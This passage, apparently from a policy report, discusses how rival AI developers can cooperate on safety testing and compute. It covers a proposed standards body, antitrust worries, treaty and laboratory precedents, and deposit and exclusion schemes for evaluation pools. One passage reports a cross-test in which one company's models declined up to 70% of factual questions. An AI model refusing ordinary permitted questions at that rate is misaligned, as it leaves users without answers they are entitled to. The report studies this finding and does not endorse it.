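A third party can reduce the exposure. If six developers all test each other's models directly, they need 30 access arrangements, because each must give five rivals access. With one outside tester they need only six, and no developer sees another's model. But the tester then holds the secrets of all six, so a leak from it would hurt them all.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

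The three largest developers in the September talks were already planning a third party of their own. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that in July he called for an American-led body to examine frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. He expected it to need a lot of money, mostly from companies, to pay for excellent staff and enough compute for large tests.

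Hassabis left open whether the proposed organization should be a partnership with the government or an industry body with powers over its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which relays reporting by The Information. That version stalled because too few people in the Trump administration backed the White House's draft executive order.

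The industry was also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thought each company should answer for its own products. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI irresponsible. Both companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord. It leaves each company in charge of its own controls, which fits Zuckerberg's position much better than a shared regulator would.

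Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began their talks before Amodei's first essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would set up SAFA without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

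SAFA would issue standards for pre-release testing, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would also turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers with their tests. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it. But they hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself, and nobody had specified what enforcement powers it would have or which other developers would join.

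These gaps matter more without government involvement. American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business. A developer, by contrast, could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. Government supervision has also helped financial self-regulators defend themselves against antitrust suits, since courts sometimes hold that Congress meant the supervising agency to decide such questions. When the White House plan stalled, the developers lost a possible source of enforcement and probably their best legal protection.

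SAFA had no confirmed launch by 5 December 2026. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic supports it. The version with federal oversight has stalled, but SAFA itself has not, because the companies' target date hasn't passed.

### Standards that smaller rivals can't afford

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and other small technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

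David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argued in his response to Amodei's second essay that audits and assessments are fixed costs. He said a large developer can spread them over a single family of models, but they would crush companies that make many small ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in revenue.

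A large company may therefore support a standard even if it does nothing for safety. If complying costs the company 10 and drives out a competitor whose departure is worth 25 to it, the company gains 15. It would also support a standard that prevented disasters, so its support is weak evidence of a standard's merits.

Competitors have abused safety standards before. In the early 1980s, American steel companies feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit, a cheaper tubing for electrical wires. Many local governments had written the association's electrical code into law. The companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court let a verdict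 against it stand. The case shows that a few companies can capture a standard-setter and that antitrust law can punish them for it. A broad antitrust exemption for AI developers might remove that protection.

The comparison is limited because the steel companies wanted to block a product that competed directly with theirs, whereas Hassabis wanted to test the most powerful AI systems. A standard that applies only above a certain capability would exempt most start-ups. But small models can be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A threshold that protects competition might therefore leave some dangerous models untested.

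SAFA's history also fits poorly with the claim that the companies invented it to avoid regulation. They first sought a body with federal oversight and went ahead on their own when the White House plan failed. Amodei has since asked for a law that could block Anthropic's own models, and says the company delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The delay was presumably expensive, and Anthropic did not need anyone else's consent for it.

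SAFA's founders may still be acting out of self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rules which slow everyone down would protect the companies already ahead. Whatever the founders intended, SAFA could also weaken the case for legislation if Congress came to think that the industry was regulating itself well enough. The membership rules will be a better test of Gomez's complaint than the founders' motives. The complaint will lose much of its force if Cohere can join, vote and pay in proportion to its size, but it will prove largely right if three companies write the standards and certify the auditors that everyone else must hire.

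### Joint work that has gone ahead

Rival developers have completed some joint safety work without an antitrust waiver. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed by both companies. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company published something unflattering about itself or a competitor, and neither ran into any obvious legal trouble.

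The exercise was also easy to agree on for other reasons. Only two companies took part, and Felstead notes that they tested models already on public sale, so neither had to reveal a future product. Neither promised to change a release because of the results. Their rivalry continued throughout. Shortly before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

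The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a more permanent arrangement. Amodei said in Google's *Frontier Model Forum* that it would help to coordinate best practices and share research. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This is similar to the sharing of cyber threat information that antitrust officials approved in 2014.

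It is harder to say how well the agreement works. Felstead found very few public details about how members share information. Some secrecy is sensible, since attackers could exploit published vulnerabilities. But outsiders can't tell how much members actually share, so the Forum is weaker evidence of success than the published cross-tests.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot across four developers in 2026. An outside evaluator like METR can examine several companies without letting them examine each other, which eases the secrecy problem and part of the antitrust problem. It also has to convince people that it is neutral. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine is hostile to Amodei's whole plan,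 and a family connection doesn't show that any result was wrong. Still, a smaller developer that already suspects a cartel would probably raise the same objection.

The three arrangements had between two and six parties, which may have helped. Having few parties can't be enough, though, because Stargate's four founding partners fell out over control. A neutral third party isn't essential either, since OpenAI and Anthropic managed without one when the models were already public. It would be much more useful for unreleased models, where a direct test reveals the most.

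Agreements with a narrow scope have the best support. The cross-tests and the Forum's agreement covered technical findings and left each company free to decide what to sell and when. That kept the legal risk low and gave the companies little reason to cheat, but it also meant that a bad result did not have to delay a release. A binding contract for cross-testing would have to specify which unreleased models members must hand over, how long before release, and who may publish the results. Members could agree to all of that and still decide separately whether to release a model. If they also promised to stop whenever a rival's model failed, the agreement would become the joint pause that Felstead warns about.

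## Testing the explanations against treaties, consortia and joint facilities

Most AI agreements are too young for anyone to know how they will end. In early December 2026 the White House Accord was less than ten weeks old, and SAFA had not opened. Older treaties and laboratories have had decades to succeed or fail, so they offer a harder test of the six explanations, which disagree on four questions:

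- Would penalties have prevented the stall? Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect so for any agreement that asks a lot of its members. Chayes and Chayes would expect clearer terms and practical help to do more.
- Do fewer parties help? On Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, removing any party improves the odds. On Tsebelis's account, it helps only if that party wants something different from the rest.
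- Did the parties lack will or capacity? Money and training can supply capacity but not will.
- Does sharing control slow a project down? Hart and Moore advised against giving two partners a veto over the same asset, whereas Adan and colleagues think members need real authority if they are to gain anything lasting.

### What statistical studies found about penalties

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

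One study might measure pollution and another torture, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This makes the results comparable but discards the size of the effects. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 both have a z-statistic of 2. The analysis is therefore better at detecting which kinds of treaty have an effect than at measuring its size.

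In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Within those five areas, they compared treaties with and without complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules or enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

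This is the best statistical support for the enforcement view. Like the missing Seoul safety frameworks, it is also evidence against the idea that publicity alone will make members keep their commitments.

But negotiators don't choose at random which agreements include penalties. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. Negotiators may also insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make penalties look less effective than they are. Hoffman and colleagues' comparison can't separate these possibilities, and it covers governments rather than companies.

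The study offers weaker evidence that small groups work better. Poirier and Hoffman describe a "suggestive" pattern in which treaties from larger negotiating forums had less effect, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms until everyone could agree. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that groups of about five parties or fewer were more effective. The World Trade Organization (WTO) doesn't fit this pattern, since it has more than 160 members and its agreements belong to the one category that consistently worked.

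### Governments that had already changed course

A treaty can look effective because the governments that sign it were going to behave well anyway. Statisticians call this selection, and it splits the difference between signatories and other countries into two parts:

observed gap = effect of the treaty on its signatories + gap that would have existed without it

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate a treaty's effect on its signatories from differences that existed before they signed. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of their yearly observations, compared with 76% for other countries.

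Much of the change came before countries signed. Among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% starting about four years before signature. After allowing for other measurable differences, von Stein could not distinguish countries in those last four years from countries that had already signed. She then adjusted for differences nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and found that the legal promise added little.

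Beth Simmons, whose earlier work had found a large effect, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They disputed von Stein's statistical method and pointed out that a treaty can attract willing governments and also hold them to their commitments. The treaty may also have changed conduct before signature, because the Fund usually pressed countries to remove their restrictions before signing, and some may have done so to qualify. A comparison of conduct before and after signature would miss that effect.

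Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed how easily selection can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses of matters that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added WTO membership as a possible cause. Chance alone should have made membership statistically significant in about 10% of the analyses, but it was significant in 34%. A treaty on trade in endangered species was significant about as often. The usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

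Their result casts doubt on some of the reported benefits of trade treaties. Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, had two of the largest beneficial effects in their data, including a reduction in child labour. Trade rules might reduce child labour by raising incomes, but countries that join trade agreements also tend to be changing in other ways.

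Selection could also explain the timing of treaty effects that Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Studies that measured from a treaty's signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman concludes that negotiating and signing change how governments think, but the same pattern would appear if governments changed their policies before signing.

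### A monitoring network without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. So far 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified, but nine of the 44 have yet to ratify, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. They are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Even if each of the 44 had independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10%.

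The signatories needed a monitoring system that would be ready when the treaty took effect, so in November 1996 they set up a preparatory commission, usually called CTBTO, to build one. Its stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the planned 321 stations, or 91%, were certified at the end of 2025. Eight more were waiting for certification, and work had not started on 13. China and the United States host working stations even though neither has ratified the treaty.

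This is strong evidence against the view that agreements without penalties must fail or ask for nothing. Members have paid for the network for almost 30 years, and its 2025 budget was about $139 million. Cooperation has been easier because a central staff certifies each station and helps maintain it, so members can see what their money has bought. It has also helped that signatories get data with other uses, including tsunami warnings, which gives them the kind of private reason to contribute that Olson and Zeckhauser described.

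Supporters of the enforcement view can reply that building sensors is the easy part. Inspectors will have the right to visit a suspected test site only after the treaty takes effect, and the states that would have the most to hide are among those holding it up. The clearance view fits both outcomes. The legal ban needed the consent of 44 particular states and stalled, while the network could go ahead with whichever states were willing.

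The ban's apparent success is also a good example of selection. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China finished in 1996, months before the treaty opened for signature. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* credits the treaty with reducing tests from more than 2,000 in the preceding decades to about a dozen in the 30 years since. The treaty may have helped to keep testing from starting again, but it can't have caused all of that drop.

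The greatest risk to the network may now be that members won't fund its renewal. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier, and only 104 members had paid in full. Members froze the 2026 budget even though some equipment is reaching the end of its useful life.

### How ITER and CERN divide the work

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is further behind its original schedule than any of the AI projects. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their agreement took effect in October 2007. Europe covers 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9.1%. According to ITER, members provide nine-tenths of these contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money.

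ITER's members first expected to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a cost of about $10 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). They added $5.2 billion in 2016 and another $5.2 billion in 2024. Operation should now start in 2034, 14 years late, and full fusion experiments in 2039, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Nobody can give a precise total cost because members supply more than 80% of the project in kind and each bears its own labour and material costs, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*.

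Each member had understandable reasons for this arrangement. Congress, for example, would not let the United States join unless American companies made at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts, and it refused to pay for cost overruns on parts made elsewhere. But when every member wants its industry to learn how to build the important parts, the work gets split into too many pieces. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which retells an article in The Economist, describes how six members divided the magnets among themselves. South Korea made four of the nine sections of the steel vacuum chamber and Europe made five, and the last section took 16 years.

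Division adds to delay because the machine has to wait for its slowest supplier. If one supplier is late by an average of one year, the project is a year late. With seven suppliers whose delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the expected wait for the last delivery is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.6 years.

No supplier has to become any less reliable for this to happen.

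Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, largely accepts this criticism. In a talk in Tokyo (*ITER*, 2026), he blamed the cost partly on organisational complexity and "political compromises", and advised future projects to avoid the "problematic sharing of deliveries". He also named technical difficulty, growing requirements and the problems of building something for the first time. These also raised the cost. Switching the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, for example, cost about $1 billion, nearly a fifth of the 2024 increase.

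ITER's recent progress makes it harder to blame the project's delays entirely on shared control. Managers reorganised the project in 2023 and replaced its assembly contracts. In 2024 and 2025 they completed 3% more construction work than planned and spent less than budgeted. In July 2026 they installed the sixth of nine modules of the reactor's core almost half a year early, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The same seven members were still supplying parts under the same formula. However, the schedule was easier to beat because it already allowed for a 14-year delay.

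Weak enforcement may also have done some damage. AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* reports that American payments fell well short of the country's 9% share every year from 2003 until at least 2017. The United States kept its seat. The in-kind formula also made expulsion harder on the other members, who would have had to find someone else to make the American parts.

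CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, divides its costs differently. Twelve countries signed its convention in 1953, and it now has 25 members. They pay in cash on a scale based mainly on national income, and the budget exceeds a billion Swiss francs a year. Because the contributions are in cash, the laboratory's managers can buy a magnet from the best supplier, although members still like to see contracts go to their own companies. Each country has one vote on the governing council, whatever it pays.

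CERN also won local consent early. Opponents forced a referendum in the canton of Geneva in June 1953, and voters accepted the laboratory by about 16,500 to 7,300. Its first accelerator started in 1957. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, largely because of the cost, though Spain later rejoined. Neither departure left a half-built machine short of money.

In the 1960s, CERN planned a second laboratory for a much larger accelerator, but the project nearly stalled because members could not agree on a site. Neither the physics nor the ability to pay was the main obstacle. Several countries offered to host the laboratory, and members argued for years. In 1968, Britain declined to take part. The British engineer John Adams then proposed building the accelerator beside the existing laboratory, where it could use the equipment already there. Members approved his plan in 1971, and the accelerator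 was running by 1976.

CERN's council can vote, by a two-thirds majority of all members, to expel a member that breaks its obligations. This is the kind of enforcement clause that Hoffman and colleagues found useful. But CERN's record can't show how much the clause matters, because the governments that join care about particle physics and would probably pay most of their dues without the threat of expulsion.

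CERN once planned to start the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest accelerator, in 2005. After a large cost overrun, it borrowed from the European Investment Bank, and the first beam circulated in September 2008. That three-year delay was much shorter than ITER's 14 years, but the collider used an existing tunnel and experienced staff, whereas ITER had to create an organisation and a new kind of machine at the same time. Universities from many countries also built much of the collider's detectors as in-kind contributions, so a project can succeed when partners contribute parts. This probably works better when the partners already know each other and one laboratory controls how the parts fit together.

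### Rival chipmakers in one laboratory

In 1987 fourteen American semiconductor companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, because they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it.

The consortium's members had planned to develop chip manufacturing processes together, but those processes were among their most valuable secrets. They soon moved most of the effort to improving the tools they bought from equipment makers. All of them needed better tools, and they could work on these together without showing rivals how they made their own chips.

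According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, members could also buy new equipment developed with SEMATECH's money six to nine months before non-members. That made the benefit excludable for a while. Three of the fourteen founders left within a few years, but the rest carried on, and the consortium outlived its federal funding, which ended in the mid-1990s.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about how joining the SEMATECH consortium affected chip companies' research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies neglect research that also helps their competitors, and a consortium binds them to pay for it, so members' spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, companies had been duplicating one another's research, so members' spending should fall. They compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH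 had reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

The fall in spending among SEMATECH's members was taken as support for sharing, which weakens the case for a subsidy because companies that save money by cooperating have their own reason to pay. The evidence is not very strong. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may already have differed from non-members. And spending figures alone can't show whether members had cut duplication or were free-riding by leaving too much to the shared laboratory.

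SEMATECH is evidence against the view that rivalry prevents cooperation, because direct competitors worked together in it for years under existing antitrust law. Rivalry changed what they shared, much as it later did in OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests.

### Eleven cases side by side

The table shows whether each suspected cause was present in the older cases and in the main AI cases. "Yes" means the condition clearly existed, whether or not it did any harm. The marks are judgments, and a reasonable reader could disagree with several.

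| Case | Weak enforcement | Lack of capacity or measures | Many consents | Dispute over control | Unequal authority | Law, secrecy or rivalry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban monitoring network | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the treaty | No | Partly | Yes | 91% of stations certified; treaty not in force |
| ITER | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Operation due 14 years late |
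| CERN | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Operating since 1957 |
| SEMATECH | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Operated with a changed programme |
| International Network's joint tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Three tests completed; one leader dropped out |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | More than 40 evaluations; publication stopped |
| White House Accord | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
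| OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Completed in 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Call opened seven months late; no winners yet |
| Stargate's joint company | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Two-party deals replaced it |
| SAFA | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Federal version stalled; launch due by early 2027 |

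Weak enforcement is the most common condition in the table, but it predicts stalls poorly. The test-ban network, the International Network, CAISI and the two companies that tested each other all got work done without penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would answer that most of this work required little sacrifice. That is fair for the companies' cross-tests but less convincing for the test-ban network, which states have funded for three decades. The radioactive waste compacts also count against the enforcement explanation, since the heavy penalty against Nebraska still didn't produce a site.

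Consents and control matter most in the cases that involve building something. ITER and Stargate both had serious disputes over who would do or own what, and both were badly delayed or ended up in a very different form than planned. The EU gigafactories have struggled mainly with consents. The joint tests needed few consents and no shared property. This supports Pressman and Wildavsky, and Hart and Moore, but only for facilities. CERN shows that two dozen governments can run a facility together if they pay in cash and leave construction to one laboratory, so the number of members seems to matter less than how many of them have to deliver or approve each part.

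Lack of capacity explains the difficulties at ITER and the International Network. It explains little about Stargate, whose partners had enough money between them. Authority is most clearly unequal in the International Network, but this has not yet caused the members with the smallest roles to leave.

Several setbacks don't fit any column well. The United States stopped taking part in the International Network's tests, stopped publishing CAISI's assessments and for years paid too little to ITER. In each case, elected officials had decided to spend their money or attention elsewhere. These setbacks can be explained afterward as failures of enforcement, since nobody could make the officials do otherwise, or as missing consent, since consent has to be renewed after every election, but neither explanation would have predicted when the changes came.

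The table is not a reliable basis for estimating how often each cause leads to a stall, because its cases are famous, and fame depends partly on how they turned out. If 40 of 100 agreements stall, and writers cover 80% of the stalled ones but only 20% of the others, then 32 of the 44 they cover will have stalled, and a reader would estimate the stall rate at 73% instead of 40%. The bias can also run the other way, because a laboratory that lasts 70 years gives historians more to write about than a consortium that never opened.

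The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause. Six causes that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, and the table has only eleven rows. The cases also weren't chosen independently of the explanations. Stargate is well known because its partners fought over control, so it was bound to support the view that such fights matter. Hand-picked cases can still refute a sweeping claim. A single network built without penalties shows that penalties aren't always necessary.

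### Observations that could settle the disputes

California's SB-53 is a useful comparison for the dispute about penalties because some companies are subject to both it and the Accord, but only SB-53 carries fines. If those companies carry out expensive steps under SB-53 but let similar steps under the Accord lapse after its last deadlines on 31 January 2027, penalties probably matter. Selection bias would be less of a concern than usual because each company would be compared with itself. If companies did equally well under both, penalties could still matter, because SB-53's fines may be too small to influence them.

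The EU gigafactories will provide something close to an experiment on whether the number of parties matters, because all the winners will work under the same rules. The first could start operating in the second half of 2028. If the consortia with the fewest partners open their centres on time and the larger ones don't, that will support Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic. If size makes no difference and the late centres are those where a partner, ministry or town wanted something else, Tsebelis's account will fit better. There will be at most seven centres, so one unlucky project could skew the comparison.

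Unpaid dues to the CTBTO could help show whether countries fall short for lack of will or lack of capacity. The organisation's report on 2026 should appear around the middle of 2027, a year after the last one. If poor countries owe most of the unpaid money, capacity is the likelier problem, whereas large debts from rich countries would suggest a lack of will. For AI testing, the clearest evidence would come from the bill to double CAISI's budget, if it passes, because the results would show how far a lack of money had held the centre back.

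Two upcoming dates should help settle whether shared control delays joint projects. ITER's managers hope to install the last module of the reactor's core in mid-2027, ahead of an earlier target of December 2027. Success would be evidence that seven members can keep to a schedule while supplying parts in kind, provided the project is managed well enough. In 2028, SB Energy is due to deliver the first part of OpenAI's Ohio campus, which it owns alone, and the first European consortia are due to open their jointly owned centres. Each project should be judged against its own promised date, with allowance for differences in permits and power supply. If the Ohio campus is delayed as much as the European centres, shared control is probably not what delays such projects.

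## What this means for AI developers pooling evaluation or compute

Those observations will take months or years, and developers who want to pool testing or computing power have to choose their terms before then. Two hypothetical coalitions of six developers show what the choices involve. The numbers keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe real companies.

### Giving results only to contributors

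The evaluation pool has the same payoffs as the earlier example. Each of the six developers pays 10 for a set of tests that is worth 4 to every developer, so each gains 14 if all pay, and a developer that alone stops paying gains 20. It gains more only because it still sees the other five sets of results. If the pool gives results only to members that paid, a developer that leaves gets nothing. With k members, each gains 4k − 10, which is −2 for two members, 2 for three and 14 for six. No developer gains by leaving the full pool, and once two have committed, each of the others gains by joining.

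But a pool can't withhold benefits such as fewer accidents. Let x be the part of the 4 that the pool can withhold. A developer that leaves the full coalition saves 10 but loses the 4 from its own set and x from each of the other five. It will stay if

4 + 5x ≥ 10,

which means x must be at least 1.2, or 30% of the value. If one of the six never joins, the minimum rises to 37.5%, because each member has fewer results to lose.

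Exclusion leaves people outside the pool worse off. Suppose each set of results prevents harm worth 20 to them if published, but only 5 if kept private. With exclusion, six developers pay, and their private sets are worth 30 to the public in total. Without it, only three would pay, but their published sets would be worth 60.

Members can limit this problem by publishing their findings about dangers and sharing only among themselves the parts that mostly help developers, such as the test software, the full logs and the fixes that worked. If the withheld parts make up more than 30% of the value, the coalition should stay together. A start-up outside the pool would still lack the fixes, and its users would be less safe. Letting small developers pay in proportion to their revenue would help them join.

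### Deposits that a free-rider loses

A deposit can keep parties in the coalition without secrecy. Gerber and Wichardt (2007) proposed in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* that each party first pay a deposit to a neutral holder. If everyone pays, each party gets its deposit back after making its promised contribution and loses it otherwise. If any party refuses to pay the deposit, the holder returns all the deposits and nobody has to contribute.

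In the example, a developer that cheats saves 10 and loses 4, so the deposit must be more than 6. With a deposit of 7, a developer that cheats gets 20 − 7 = 13, less than the 14 it gets by paying. Refusing to make the deposit doesn't help either, because the scheme then lapses and everyone gets 0. The six developers can publish all their results, which would be worth 120 to the public.

Whoever holds the deposits needs very little power, since they only have to refuse refunds, and the pool can require members to prove they contributed. That proof may still be hard to judge if a member hands over stale test questions. If the holder catches only a quarter of such cases, the deposit must be more than 24. Forfeited money should go to someone outside the pool, or members will profit from accusing each other.

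Deposits have a serious weakness: any one developer can block the scheme. If two refuse, one changing its mind isn't enough, so the six may never start. Requiring only five deposits would stop a single developer from blocking the scheme, but the sixth would then gain 20 while the five gained 10 each, and everyone would wait for the others. In laboratory experiments reported in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) found that deposits came close to full efficiency when everyone had to join. When partial membership was enough, deposits helped much less and sometimes made matters worse.

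A small developer may also struggle to find more than 16 in cash for its tests and deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest working in steps. If the six developers run their tests in ten rounds that each cost 1, a deposit of just over 0.6 is enough, and members can reuse the same money in the next round.

### Who sees an unreleased model

Pool members are rivals, so they shouldn't inspect one another's models. The pool should send in its own staff instead, and their level of access can depend on how much the model has changed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests black-box access for a minor update, some access to the model's internal workings for a significant improvement, and full access for a very large one. It also lists safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire, rooms where inspectors read documents on site,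 and escorts.

These safeguards don't stop testers from remembering what they learned at the last company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A pool that accepted this rule would need six separate teams, one for each company. If each team had five people, the total would be $10.5 million a year, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee at CAISI. The six companies could easily afford that, but finding 30 qualified people would be harder, and each team would know only one company's models.

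### Who may publish

Developers have been reluctant to give up control over outside evaluators' reports. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for these evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

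In November, OpenAI announced different arrangements with four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff Apollo meets. Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article takes most of these terms from the announcements.

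A pool could replace separate negotiations with one set of terms, where six developers and four assessors would otherwise need 24 contracts. The terms should list the permitted reasons for removing text before anyone runs a test, set a deadline for objections, and let the assessors say how much the developer removed. Withholding details that would help an attacker and protecting trade secrets both seem legitimate reasons. The trade secret reason is easier to abuse, because a fact about how a model works can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. Someone other than the developer should decide whether such a fact can be removed.

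### When a test would delay a release

Suppose a member of the evaluation pool fails a test shortly before a release. Staying in the pool gains it 14 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.8, those future gains are worth 14 × 0.8/0.2 = 56 today. The member would accept a delay that lost it 50, but would leave rather than accept one that lost it 60. The pool therefore can't enforce delays that lose a member more than 56, and the most important delays may involve losses that large.

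False alarms make shared evaluation harder to implement. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent tests, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Having a second team repeat every failed test would cut this to 3%. But if a single test catches 80% of dangerous models, requiring two failures would catch only 64%. Before they know whose model will be affected, members have to decide whether they would rather fail safe models or pass dangerous ones. They shouldn't score each other's tests, since the other members profit when one member's release is delayed.

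The pool could only report the result to the developer's board and the government by a fixed date, and leave the release decision to the developer. That would also avoid the antitrust risk of a joint pause. Each developer could promise in its own safety framework to delay a model that fails, and California could fine a large developer that broke the promise.

### Dividing a compute pool

In the second coalition, six developers each put in machines that supply 100 units of computing a month, so the pool has 600. A member needs 200 extra units in a month when it releases a model. In other months, its own machines are enough. Without sharing, the six would have to buy 1,200 units to be sure of 200 each.

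Three releases in the same month use up the pool, and a fourth causes a shortage by raising demand to 800. If each member releases a model in one month out of three and the dates are unrelated, four or more releases will coincide in 10% of months. But rivals may well time their releases in response to each other. In a busy month when each member has a 50% chance of releasing, the risk of a shortage is 34%.

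Suppose four members release at the same time. A unit is worth 3 to each of the three large members and 1 to the smallest, because it has fewer customers waiting.

| Rule | What the smallest member gets | Value of all the work done |
|---|---|---|
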